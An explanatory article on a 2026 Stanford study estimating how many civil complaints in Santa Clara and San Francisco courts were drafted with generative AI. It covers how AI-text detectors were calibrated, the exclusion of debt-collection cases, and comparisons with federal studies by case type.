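# Case types and the debt-collection exclusion in Stanford's 2026 study of AI use in Bay Area lawsuits

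## What did the Stanford study count?

In November 2026, Stanford University researchers published an estimate of how often people who file lawsuits in American state courts draft them with generative AI such as ChatGPT. The public broadcaster KQED's article *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. That figure excludes debt-collection cases, in which a lender, debt buyer or collector sues to recover money owed, usually on a consumer account such as a credit card.

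What that fraction means depends on which papers the researchers looked at, and so on some ordinary court vocabulary.

### Civil suits in a California superior court

In a civil lawsuit, the plaintiff asks a court to make the defendant pay money, do something or stop doing something. Nearly all such suits in California begin in a superior court, the trial court of a county. Each of the state's 58 counties has one, and these courts also hear many other kinds of cases. The largest, in Los Angeles, serves about 10 million residents, and Stanford Law School's *Leveraging Technology to Improve Access to LA Courts* lists civil, criminal, family and juvenile matters among that court's cases.

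A plaintiff starts a civil suit by filing a complaint, which names the parties, states the facts the plaintiff relies on and says what the plaintiff wants. A worker suing over unpaid wages would say who employed her, when she worked, what she was paid and what she should have been paid, then give the legal grounds for her claim and ask for the difference. She would file the complaint with a cover sheet, where she or her lawyer marks the case type, the court's category for the suit, such as contract, personal injury or employment.

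She must then have the complaint delivered to the employer, who normally has 30 days to respond. The usual response is an answer, which admits or denies the complaint's allegations, though a defendant can also challenge the complaint as legally insufficient. If the defendant doesn't respond, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which decides the case in the plaintiff's favor. If the defendant fights the case, both sides file motions (requests for a ruling) and supporting briefs, which together can soon run longer than the complaint.

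Some complaints contain very little prose to check for AI writing. California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, publishes forms for common kinds of suit, and a plaintiff can complete one largely by ticking boxes and writing a few lines. Other plaintiffs or their lawyers write the whole complaint, which can run to dozens of pages.

Some cases that people loosely call civil do not start with a complaint. A divorce starts with a petition, as does the probate of a will. Small claims court, where an individual can sue for up to $12,500 without a lawyer, uses its own short claim form. Evictions, legally called unlawful detainers, do start with a complaint.

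### Plaintiffs with and without lawyers

Individuals can go to court without a lawyer, and courts call those who do self-represented or pro se litigants. A corporation in California generally has to appear through a lawyer, except in small claims. Self-represented plaintiffs are therefore nearly always individuals, while lawyers file for both businesses and individuals.

Figures on how many people go without a lawyer can mislead here, because they often cover both sides of a case. A Stanford panel in April 2026 said three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*. Many of those litigants are defendants, who did not write the complaint. The share of suits that self-represented people start can be much smaller. In the federal courts, it held at about 11% for years before rising to 16.8% in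 fiscal year 2025, according to *Pro Se Automation*, a study of roughly 4.6 million federal civil cases that excludes suits by prisoners. State courts hear a different mix of disputes, so the federal percentage does not apply to Santa Clara or San Francisco, but the share of litigants without a lawyer also differs there from the share of suits such people start.

The self-represented label also describes only who appears in the case, so a lawyer, a friend or a chatbot may have written part of a self-represented plaintiff's complaint. California allows lawyers to help draft documents for people who otherwise act alone, and the documents don't have to disclose the help.

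### The study and its courts

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) carried out the research. Their paper is titled *Detection Objection*. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor, co-wrote it, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Stanford HAI's own account, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, came out on November 19, 2026, the same day as the two news reports.

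In the three years before the study, lawyers, district attorneys and even judges signed documents citing cases that do not exist, a typical error of language models. Judges had noticed the problem, but these incidents show only that some people use AI carelessly, not how many people use it. To find out, the researchers collected complaints from county courts and estimated what share had AI help. The study covers four state courts, but the headline figure of "more than a third" comes from two of them, the superior courts of Santa Clara and San Francisco counties. These neighboring counties are in a region where much of the AI industry has its offices, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for California, let alone the country.

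The study is new largely because it covers state courts. The researchers describe it as the first attempt at such a measurement in state trial courts, which, as KQED notes, handle nearly all of the country's cases. The National Center for State Courts, which compiles court statistics, counted 12.5 million civil cases filed in state courts in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Earlier work had looked mostly at federal courts. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a commentary on one such federal study, notes that its first recommendation was to repeat the work with state court data, and adds that the shortage of legal help is most acute in state courts.

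### The headline figure and its trend

The trend over time is clearest in Santa Clara. Stanford HAI reports that almost none of the complaints it examined there from 2022 showed signs of AI help, while over a third of those from 2026 did. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so almost every complaint from that year predates easy public access to such a tool. A sound method should find almost nothing in 2022, so the low starting point is partly a check on the measurement. The rise was steepest among people without lawyers, though complaints by attorneys also contributed.

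The researchers estimated the share of complaints with "signs of AI use," meaning those that looked more like filings in which judges had found fabricated citations than like filings from before ChatGPT. This estimate describes a whole set of filings and does not determine whether any single complaint involved AI. It also does not distinguish plaintiffs who had a chatbot write every page from those who asked it to tidy up a draft.

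The study was published on November 19, so its 2026 figure can only include complaints filed by the middle of that month. If AI use was still rising during 2026, the share for the full year could be higher.

KQED gives one fraction, more than a third, for "Santa Clara and San Francisco counties". This could be a pooled figure, or it could mean that each county's share exceeds a third. HAI's statement confirms the figure for Santa Clara alone, but San Francisco's share could be somewhat higher or lower than Santa Clara's.

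The two accounts also describe the pool of cases slightly differently. KQED refers to civil lawsuits "other than debt collection cases", while HAI's summary sentence refers to "examined" complaints and does not mention debt. Both wordings indicate a selected set of cases, so neither supports the claim that a third of all lawsuits in these counties involve AI. Read strictly, the word "complaint" also excludes divorces, probate cases and small claims, which open with other documents, but it does not by itself exclude evictions. Evictions could lower the average because they are numerous and landlords can file them on a standard form.

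Two studies of federal lawsuits flagged AI use in far less than a third of complaints. *The New Pro Se* (2026), from the Miami Law & AI Lab at the University of Miami, drew on about 2.8 million filings and then examined complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and certain other statutory cases. It put the AI-flagged share at 13.9%, after subtracting the share its measure would flag in complaints from before generative AI. *Pro Se Automation* flagged over 18% of the complaints it sampled from 2026. These studies differ too much from Stanford's to conclude that Bay Area plaintiffs use AI two or three times as much as federal ones. The Miami figure averages over the whole period since generative AI became widely available, including the early months when few people used it, and it omits complaints on standard forms. The Stanford figure is for 2026 alone, includes suits by lawyers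 and omits debt collection. The studies also detected AI differently, and any of these differences could change the result by many points.

### Opening papers only

The researchers counted complaints, which plaintiffs file to begin lawsuits. Their figure therefore excludes answers, motions and briefs, and everything defendants file. It leaves out a tenant who asks a chatbot to help her answer an eviction suit, and a company whose lawyers use AI to write a motion to dismiss. If defendants in a given type of case use AI more than plaintiffs do, a study of complaints will miss most of the AI use there.

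Complaints are also unlikely to contain the citation errors that made AI in court notorious, because a complaint mainly alleges facts, whereas a brief argues from earlier decisions and has to cite them. Broadband Breakfast quotes Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado, as putting the number of recorded incidents in federal courts at 1,000 or more, but he was speaking of lawyers' briefs. The Stanford percentage measures AI assistance with writing, so a complaint can count towards it and still be entirely accurate.

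The percentage also does not show whether AI has increased the number of lawsuits. It would rise if the plaintiffs and lawyers who already file suits began drafting them with a chatbot, or if AI allowed people to sue who would otherwise have given up. Only the second change would give the courts more work. State courts nationwide received 11.3 million civil cases in 2022 and over a million more than that in 2023, with contract disputes driving the increase. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 that court administrators do not know for certain whether generative AI caused any of the growth. Courts usually classify debt-collection suits as contract cases, so part of the increase may have come from lenders and debt buyers filing more of them, with or without AI.

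## How did the researchers decide that a complaint showed signs of AI?

A complaint does not normally record whether its author used AI, so the researchers inferred this from the wording. They used AI detectors, programs that score how likely it is that a language model wrote or edited a text. The unmodified programs performed poorly on court papers, and the researchers spent much of the study measuring and correcting for the programs' errors.

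### Why legal text is hard for detectors

Early detectors relied mainly on two measures, which the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily) explains in *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (2026). Perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word, and burstiness measures how much the sentences vary in length and structure. AI prose tends to be predictable and even, so the detectors treated low values on both as signs of AI. But people who write in a strict formal style, or in a language they don't speak fluently, also produce low values, and the detectors often flagged them wrongly. Much legal prose is formal in this way. An employment complaint recites the elements of each claim in words that thousands of earlier complaints have used, so it would look predictable even if a person wrote it.

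Newer detectors learn from large collections of human and AI text. The best known is Pangram, a commercial product. Its developers also generate AI imitations of real human texts and retrain the detector on the examples it gets wrong. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reports that Pangram 4 wrongly flagged 0.0041% of human-written English texts in the company's own tests. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI found no false positives among 495 human-written articles.

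Those results may not carry over to law. Stanford HAI points out that legal writing draws on a narrower vocabulary than general speech and repeats boilerplate, standard wording reused with little change from one document to the next. Both give a detector less evidence to judge by. The training data for commercial detectors may also have included no legal writing. Georgetown Law had raised a similar objection to an earlier federal study that relied on Pangram, because the accuracy test cited in that study included no legal text. Pangram's marketing piece *AI detection for legal professionals*, however, states that the company has tuned its product to reduce false positives from boilerplate, statutory language and passages full of citations. Such tuning could also make the detector miss boilerplate that a chatbot produced.

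Tests on another kind of specialized writing suggest that detectors can miss a lot of AI text. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) took passages from mathematics-heavy scientific papers written before ChatGPT, had recent language models rewrite them, and ran detectors on both versions. On text extracted from PDFs, Pangram 4 caught 69% of the ordinary prose that leading models had written, but only 32% of the mathematical proofs. EditLens, an open-source detector that estimates how heavily AI has edited a text, caught at most a quarter of the AI prose and under 1% of the proofs when its threshold was set to flag one human-written passage in a thousand. Complaints differ from mathematical proofs, but much of the wording in both is set by convention.

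The Stanford researchers ran one detector on a single batch of Santa Clara complaints from 2026 and found that it classed as few as 10% or as many as 98% of them as AI-written, depending on its settings, Stanford HAI reports. The most familiar setting is the threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI. Lowering it catches more AI text but also mislabels more human writing. Users also choose whether a "mixed" result counts as AI and whether to submit a whole document or one passage at a time. The journal *Nature* found in its own tests that the same passage could score differently alone and inside the full article, 科技日报 reports.

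### From fabricated citations to PhantomDocket

To choose among settings, researchers need texts whose origin they already know. Human examples are easy to find because courts keep filings from before ChatGPT. Reliable AI examples are much scarcer because few litigants say that a chatbot wrote their papers. Researchers can generate complaints with AI themselves, but their prompts may produce complaints quite unlike those that real plaintiffs file.

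The Stanford team turned to filings that had already got someone into trouble. Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, mostly citations of nonexistent cases. In one typical decision, a federal judge in Arizona found that 12 of the 19 cases cited in a lawyer's brief were fabricated, misleading or unsupported (Cronkite News, 2025). Stanford HAI treats mistakes this bad as proof that the filer used AI.

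The database held more than 1,200 cases by April 2026, about 800 of them from American courts, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). By mid-November the worldwide total had passed 2,000 decisions, most of them involving people without lawyers, Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The researchers used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had flagged fake citations, Focal News reports.

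The researchers combined these filings with comparison filings, called controls, to create PhantomDocket. It is a benchmark, a collection of texts with known answers that anyone can use to test a detector. Stanford HAI reports that when the researchers tried Pangram and EditLens, the detectors either failed to pick out the AI filings or needed extensive tuning before they worked.

Good controls resemble the AI filings in everything except the use of AI, including the kind of document, court and author. If most of the filings with fake citations came from people without lawyers and most of the controls came from law firms, a detector could pass the test by separating amateurs from professionals. It would then flag self-represented plaintiffs who had not used AI. Stanford HAI describes the controls as carefully crafted.

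Tuning a detector on human text from the field where it will be used does help. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh, a language that barely appeared in most of their training data. One publicly available detector flagged 81% of the human-written passages as AI. After the researchers set other detectors' thresholds using human-written Kazakh, those detectors wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of new human text, but they missed much of the AI text. Huang and colleagues saw a clearer gain when they reset Pangram's threshold using human passages from scientific papers. Its detection rate for AI proofs rose from 32% to 66%, with one false alarm per thousand human passages.

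### From scores to a percentage

Even a well-tuned detector makes errors, so the share of complaints it flags is not the share that had AI help. The researchers therefore developed ScoreMix, a method that calibrates a detector's scores and uses them to estimate the share of a whole group of filings written with AI help. This estimate is the study's headline share of complaints with "signs of AI use", meaning they are closer to filings with fake citations than to filings from before ChatGPT.

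Estimating the share of AI text in a group of documents is easier than judging each document, and other researchers have done it without classifying individual texts. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues introduced a method that treats a large collection of documents as a mixture of human and AI text and calculates which proportions would make the observed wording most probable. They applied it to peer reviews of papers submitted to AI conferences and found that language models had probably written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026).

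A textbook formula shows the basic logic of correcting for a detector's errors. It is not ScoreMix. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI-assisted texts that it correctly flags. The formula holds because every flagged complaint is either AI-assisted and correctly flagged or human-written and wrongly flagged.

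Suppose a detector flags 40% of a set of complaints, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 95%. The estimated prevalence is (40 − 5) / (95 − 5), or about 39%. In a set of 1,000 complaints, about 389 would have had AI help, and the detector would flag 369 of them, along with 31 of the 611 that people wrote alone. The estimate is close to the 40% flagged because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But about 8% of the 400 flagged complaints would have been written without AI, so a detector that gives a good estimate for the group would not be reliable enough to prove that a particular plaintiff used AI.

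The same arithmetic shows how one set of complaints can produce both 10% and 98%. The table uses invented error rates and assumes that 35% of the complaints had AI help.

| Setting | AI-assisted complaints flagged | Human-written complaints flagged | Share of all complaints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 29% | 0% | 10% |
| Moderate | 95% | 5% | 36.5% |
| Loose | 100% | 97% | 98% |

In principle, the formula recovers 35% from every row, but the loose setting is useless in practice because it flags nearly every complaint, so the estimate depends on tiny differences. If the researchers believed its false-positive rate was 96% rather than 97%, their estimate would jump from about 33% to 50%. With the strict setting, the estimate instead depends heavily on knowing that the detector catches 29% of AI-assisted complaints, rather than 20% or 40%.

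Any correction of this kind assumes that the detector's error rates are the same on the new documents as on the test documents. The false-positive rate is fairly easy to check, since courts hold plenty of complaints from before ChatGPT. The detection rate is harder to check, because the result depends on how closely the known AI filings resemble the AI-assisted complaints that nobody has caught.

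### Do filings with fake citations resemble ordinary complaints?

Signs of AI are likely to differ between briefs and complaints. Fake citations turn up mainly in briefs and motions, and a complaint may cite no cases. A detector tuned on briefs may also rely on signs that appear mostly in legal argument, such as the way a chatbot summarizes a precedent, which a complaint about a car accident would lack.

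Someone who submits an invented case has probably not checked the text and may have pasted it in unedited. A careful lawyer who asks for a draft, rewrites half of it and verifies the rest leaves far fewer signs of AI. Georgetown Law cites one experiment in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%, and other research in which mixing human and machine writing also lowered accuracy. The database records only what judges noticed and wrote about, and Princeton University warns that the database does not track all AI use in court filings.

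The known examples also come partly from older chatbots than those that plaintiffs used in 2026, because judges rule on fake citations some time after the filing. KQED reports that the researchers expect detection to become harder as developers train language models to imitate human writing.

All of these differences lower the estimate. Suppose the detector catches 95% of the filings with fake citations but only 60% of ordinary AI-assisted complaints, with a 5% false-positive rate. A flagged share of 40% then implies a true prevalence of 35/55, or about 64%, but a researcher who used the 95% rate would report only 39%. This is probably the main reason Stanford HAI calls its estimates conservative. ScoreMix counts filings that are closer to blatant, unchecked AI text than to human text, so it can easily count a complaint that a chatbot only tidied up as human-written.

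The estimate may still not be conservative, because other errors would push it up. Some filings with fake citations are partly human work, as when a lawyer wrote the brief and took only the case research from a chatbot. Detectors would score these lower than fully AI-written text. If plaintiffs let chatbots write more of their complaints than those lawyers did of their briefs, the true detection rate would be higher than the measured one, and the corrected estimate would be too high.

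The false-positive rate could also have risen since 2022. Plaintiffs' firms write new templates, and people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it. With a flagged share of 40% and a detection rate of 95%, a false-positive rate of 20% instead of 5% would lower the prevalence estimate to about 27%. But a general change in legal writing would not cause this unless the new wording also resembled the filings with fake citations.

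Georgetown Law also worries about people who write English as a second language. Earlier research found that detectors disproportionately flagged their writing as AI, and many self-represented litigants are in this group. The complaints from 2022 provide some evidence against this bias. Immigrants without lawyers were suing in Santa Clara before ChatGPT existed, so if their style alone triggered the method, it should have found many signs of AI that year too, but it found almost none. This evidence would be strongest if the researchers had tested the method on early complaints that they had not used to set its baseline, because a method will score the complaints it was calibrated on as human almost by design.

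### Scanned pages and short texts

AI detectors need machine-readable text, but some complaints are filed on paper because California exempts people without lawyers from mandatory electronic filing. The court scans these complaints, and optical character recognition (OCR) software must then convert the images into text, which introduces errors.

Reading text from page images with OCR software barely lowers Pangram's detection rate for prose when the pages are clean. Huang and colleagues tested Pangram on text extracted directly from PDFs and on OCR text from images of the same pages. With recalibrated thresholds, the detection rate for prose was 87% on the extracted text and 86% on the OCR text. For proofs, where a misread symbol does more harm, it fell from 66% to 50%. A complaint is closer to prose, so the prose result is the better guide. But these researchers used crisp images of typeset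 pages, and a county court's scans can include crooked pages, date stamps over the text and handwriting in the margins. Calibrating on older scans from the same court would show whether such noise causes false positives, but would not recover AI text that Pangram misses because of it. Any missed AI text would be mostly in complaints by self-represented people, the group with the steepest measured rise.

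Very short texts cause a different problem, because a detector builds up evidence word by word. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) examines what happens when researchers set a threshold on longer passages and then apply it to shorter ones. The scores of short human texts vary more, just as the share of heads varies more in ten coin tosses than in a thousand, so more of them cross the threshold by chance. If the average human score stays the same at every length, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate on the original passages has a rate of about 5% on texts half as long and 12% on texts a quarter as long.

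Real detectors did not all behave this way. Janga and Zhan set thresholds so that detectors would wrongly flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). At its threshold, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of human passages of 10 tokens and 17% of those of 50 tokens. A simpler detector, which scores how predictable a text is, flagged only 1% of the 10-token passages, because its average score for human text changes with length. Even with a separate threshold for each length, the best detector caught only 59% of AI passages of 200 tokens.

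Most complaints that a lawyer or a chatbot writes from scratch are much longer than that, and the experiment did not include Pangram or EditLens. The problem mainly affects complaints on court forms, where the plaintiff may write only a paragraph. Running a detector on the whole page would mostly score the form's printed text, while running it on only the plaintiff's words would give it very little evidence.

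Janga and Zhan also found that the same threshold could produce very different error rates on different kinds of writing. At 50 tokens, the threshold that gave the simpler detector a 5% false-positive rate overall wrongly flagged 13% of Wikipedia passages but under 1% of news passages. Personal injury and contract complaints are also written differently, so a detector with an acceptable average error could still overstate AI use in one and understate it in the other.

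### What a sign of AI use leaves open

A high Pangram score means that the finished prose reads like AI writing, not that AI did most of the work. *Nature* submitted an article by Elena Vicario, who directs research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, to Pangram. She said that the ideas and first draft were entirely her own, and that she had used AI only to polish the wording before further human editing. An older version of Pangram rated the article 100% AI and Pangram 4 rated it 96%, according to 科技日报. Pangram explained that its software divides a text into segments, classifies each as closer to AI, human or mixed writing, and calculates the overall percentage from those classifications.

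The wording also can't show whether a lawyer checked the complaint. If a lawyer verifies every allegation in an AI draft but leaves the sentences unchanged, the complaint gets the same score as if she had never read it. And if a law firm once had a chatbot rewrite its standard complaint, every later complaint based on that template could show signs of AI, even if nobody at the firm used the chatbot again.

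Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI who did not take part in the study, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document doesn't mean the document is good or bad. Dan Ho, the study's co-author, thinks AI could improve the complaints of people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge, but he worries about arguments that courts shouldn't trust even though they cite real cases.

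Court outcomes would not settle the question either. *The New Pro Se* examined whether the outcomes of federal suits by self-represented plaintiffs changed after generative AI became available. If courts dismissed more of these suits, the cause could be poor AI drafting, or it could be that chatbots helped people file weak claims they would otherwise have dropped. In the second case, the complaints might be better written than the plaintiffs could have managed alone and still fail.

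## Which kinds of civil lawsuit showed AI use?

The Stanford study's headline figure is an average over all civil suits except debt collection, including contract, personal injury and employment disputes, so it can't show which kinds contain the most AI-assisted writing. The results differ by filer. In Santa Clara County, Focal News reports, 72% of complaints by self-represented plaintiffs showed signs of AI use in 2026, up from 19% in 2024. About a third of complaints by attorneys did too.

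| Complaints | Year | Share with signs of AI use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-debt civil suits, Santa Clara and San Francisco | 2026 | More than a third | KQED, Focal News |
| Examined complaints, Santa Clara | 2022 | Near zero | Stanford HAI |
| Examined complaints, Santa Clara | 2026 | More than a third | Stanford HAI |
| Self-represented plaintiffs, Santa Clara | 2024 | 19% | Focal News |
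| Self-represented plaintiffs, Santa Clara | 2026 | 72% | Focal News |
| Attorneys, Santa Clara | 2026 | About a third | Focal News |

The self-represented percentages are less certain than the county total because they come from only some of the complaints. For 2026, a result of 72% from a sample of 50 self-represented complaints would have a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 83%. With 500 complaints, the interval would be about 68% to 76%. Even the wider range is far above 19%, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Detector errors would add to the uncertainty.

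The Santa Clara figures also suggest that lawyers wrote most of the complaints with signs of AI. If self-represented plaintiffs filed 10% of the examined complaints, and the rates were 72% for them and 33% for lawyers, the county total would be about 37% (0.10 × 72 + 0.90 × 33), and lawyers would account for four-fifths of it. If self-represented plaintiffs had filed 30%, the total would be about 45%, which the researchers would probably not have described as "more than a third".

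This calculation assumes that the attorney figure leaves out debt-collection suits, as the headline figure does. Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026) mentions the exclusion just before it gives the self-represented percentages, without specifying which results it applies to. Whether the exclusion applies could matter a great deal for the attorney figure, but it hardly matters for self-represented plaintiffs, because companies file nearly all collection suits and need a lawyer to do so.

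### How California courts sort civil suits

California's civil case cover sheet, form CM-010, groups case types under broad headings, with a box to tick for each type. Several headings use the word "tort", which means a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which a court can award damages.

| Heading on the cover sheet | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Auto tort | Car accidents, uninsured motorist claims |
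| Other personal injury, property damage and wrongful death | Medical malpractice, product liability, asbestos |
| Other torts | Civil rights, defamation, fraud, unfair business practices |
| Employment | Wrongful termination, other employment disputes |
| Contract | Breach of contract or warranty, collections, insurance coverage |
| Real property | Eminent domain, wrongful eviction |
| Unlawful detainer | Residential and commercial evictions |
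| Judicial review | Writs of mandate, petitions about arbitration awards |
| Provisionally complex | Antitrust, securities, construction defects, mass torts |
| Enforcement of judgment and miscellaneous | Racketeering, complaints that fit no other box |

These labels describe the legal ground of a suit, with little about who is suing whom. The contract heading covers both a homeowner suing a builder over a leaking roof and a bank suing a customer over an unpaid credit card. Leaving out debt collection therefore requires dividing the contract heading, which has separate boxes for collections.

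A suit can raise several claims, but the plaintiff can tick only one box for case type on the form. A worker might allege that her employer fired her for reporting discrimination and also owes her a bonus under her contract. She is supposed to tick the box that fits her main claim. A plaintiff without a lawyer may not recognize the legal terms and may tick a catch-all box instead. Researchers who sorted suits by reading the complaints instead of using the ticked box would classify some suits differently. Many of those suits would probably come from self-represented plaintiffs, the group with the most AI use, so the sorting method could noticeably change the results for a small category.

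### How the mix of filers can mislead

One type of case can show signs of AI more often than another simply because more of its plaintiffs lack lawyers. Suppose that in every type of case, 72% of self-represented complaints and 33% of attorney complaints show signs of AI, as in Santa Clara overall. If self-represented plaintiffs file 5% of car accident suits and 50% of civil rights suits, about 35% of car accident complaints and 53% of civil rights complaints would show signs of AI.

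The mix of lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs can reverse a comparison between case types. In the invented example below, both groups use AI more in employment suits than in defamation suits, yet defamation suits have the higher overall rate of AI use.

| | Employment | Defamation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of complaints by self-represented plaintiffs | 5% | 50% |
| Signs of AI among self-represented plaintiffs | 80% | 65% |
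| Signs of AI among attorneys | 40% | 25% |
| Signs of AI in all complaints | 42% | 45% |

To avoid this, a researcher can compare self-represented complaints only with each other, or recalculate both totals as if self-represented plaintiffs filed the same share of complaints in each type. If that share were 10%, the totals would be 44% for employment and 29% for defamation.

In federal court, the share of cases involving someone without a lawyer varies widely by case type. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), also available online as *Pro Se Automation*, reports a share of 51% in the main civil rights category, 31% in foreclosure, 18% in employment and 10% in general contract disputes, but only about 3% in motor vehicle injury and patent cases. These figures cover fiscal years 2015 to 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Part of the reason for the differences is money.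 Injury lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so a plaintiff without savings can still hire one.

These shares appear to include cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer. That would explain why the share reaches 87% in rent, lease and ejectment cases, since tenants sued by their landlords in state court sometimes move the case to federal court without a lawyer. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to who writes the complaints.

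### Where self-representation grew in federal court

Shah and Levy expected AI to increase self-representation most where writing the opening papers is most of the work. They built a simple model in which a person hires a lawyer if the lawyer is worth at least the price. AI makes it easier to handle a case alone, which lowers the value of a lawyer by some amount, *a*. The people who stop hiring lawyers are those who had valued one at only slightly more than the price. For a case type *n*, the self-represented share then rises by approximately:

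change in share ≈ *a* × *f*ₙ(*p*ₙ)

Here *p*ₙ is the price of a lawyer, and *f*ₙ(*p*ₙ) is the density of people for whom hiring one was a close decision. If a lawyer charges $5,000 and AI lowers her value to each client by $1,000, a person who had valued her at $5,600 will now go without a lawyer, while one who had valued her at $50,000 will still hire her. A dispute over a credit report may attract many people who were close to going without a lawyer, but a patent suit attracts few. The model also allows for people who would not have sued without AI.

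To test the idea, the researchers ranked 86 federal case types by how often people represented themselves before AI. They split the list at the median, weighted by the number of cases, and called the 48 types with higher self-represented shares "simple" and the other 38 "complex". After 2022, the self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group but barely changed in the complex one. Shah and Levy report that growth was among the strongest in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, with essentially no growth in patent and securities cases.

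Self-represented cases in the simple group also became more active. The average number of docket entries (motions, orders and other steps recorded by the court) in a case's first 180 days rose from 16.4 before AI to 24.3 in the second quarter of 2025. In the complex group, the average went from 19.0 to 19.2.

The labels "simple" and "complex" are rough. Racketeering suits count as simple, although they have demanding rules about what a plaintiff must allege. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was 9.2% for consumer credit, the lowest in the simple group, and 9.0% for naturalization applications, the highest in the complex group. Shah and Levy repeated the comparison between the groups with other cutoffs and found a similar gap each time, so the general pattern does not depend on the exact cutoff. But a cutoff above 9.2% would move consumer credit into the complex group,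 and a comparison between two large groups can't show how much any one case type grew.

Self-representation is only indirect evidence of AI use. The researchers separately used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, to check a random sample of 200 complaints per year from 2019 to 2026, taken from a public archive of federal court documents. Pangram flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

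In the 2026 sample, 36 of 200 complaints (18%) were flagged, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 24%. Divided among ten case types, the sample would have only about 20 complaints in each, far too few for a useful comparison. It also overrepresents lawyers' complaints, because the archive depends on uploads by users who are mostly attorneys, journalists and researchers. If self-represented plaintiffs use AI more than lawyers do, the true federal share was probably higher than 18%.

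### AI-style text in civil rights and statutory cases

*The New Pro Se* comes closer to measuring AI use by case type, because it connects changes in self-representation to the text of complaints in two large categories. It first compares the share of self-represented plaintiffs in federal cases before and after ChatGPT's release, using cases filed from fiscal year 2008 to 2025. The share rose in most categories, but by very different amounts.

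| Federal case category | Change in self-represented share of plaintiffs (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Other statutory | +8.28 |
| Civil rights | +7.44 |
| Real property | +7.23 |
| Torts | +5.23 |
| Tax | +4.67 |
| Contract | +3.28 |
| Forfeiture and penalty | +1.08 |
| Labor | +0.61 |
| Intellectual property | +0.14 |
| Social Security | −2.31 |
| Immigration | −3.73 |

The self-represented share of "other statutory" cases, a mixed category of suits under particular laws, rose from 11.23% to 19.51%, an increase of nearly three-quarters. In civil rights cases the share rose by about a quarter, from 28.16% to 35.60%, so the increases were not simply proportional to the earlier shares.

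The study then examines 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in these two categories. Its AI measure combines three features: how uniform sentence lengths are, how many words typical of AI writing appear, and how varied the vocabulary is. A complaint is flagged if its combined score exceeds a threshold calibrated on complaints from before ChatGPT. Net of the pre-ChatGPT baseline, the flagged share is 13.9% for complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely, 4.3% for those on court forms, and 9.8% for both kinds together.

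AI use shows up more often in free-form complaints than in court forms, which complicates comparisons between case types. If plaintiffs in one type of case mostly use forms and those in another mostly write their own complaints, the second type will show more AI use even if equal numbers of people consulted a chatbot.

Several checks support the measure. The flagged share rose along with estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users, both in civil rights cases and in other statutory cases. The share of complaints meeting the thresholds for all three features also rose, from 2.08% before ChatGPT's release to 8.31% after, a pattern that a common cause such as AI drafting would produce. The estimate is less certain, since it ranges from 10.3% to 15.4% depending on the threshold.

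The study's AI estimate covers only civil rights and other statutory cases, which were chosen because self-representation had grown so much in them. The estimate can't be generalized to the rest of the federal docket, and without a similar text analysis of contract or injury complaints, the study can't show that plaintiffs in the two chosen categories used AI more than others. The flagged share of free-form complaints also varied widely by region. Before subtracting the baseline, it was 14.9% in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and 33.3% in the Tenth, which covers Colorado and several nearby states. These figures don't clearly show that federal plaintiffs in the West used AI more than those elsewhere.

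Among free-form complaints in cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of those flagged for AI use and 53.6% of the others. This gap may exist only because AI users brought more of the kinds of claim that courts usually dismiss. Flagged complaints also cited more law, with a median of 6.01 citations per thousand words, compared with 4.40 in unflagged complaints.

### Can the federal pattern be applied to California?

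Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect in state courts, where fees are usually lower and rules simpler. They note that the federal filing fee of $405 is about double the median state fee, and that most state courts require a complaint only to explain what the dispute is about. Both points apply less well to California, because they list it among the states with fees close to the federal level, and its law requires a complaint to state the facts behind each claim.

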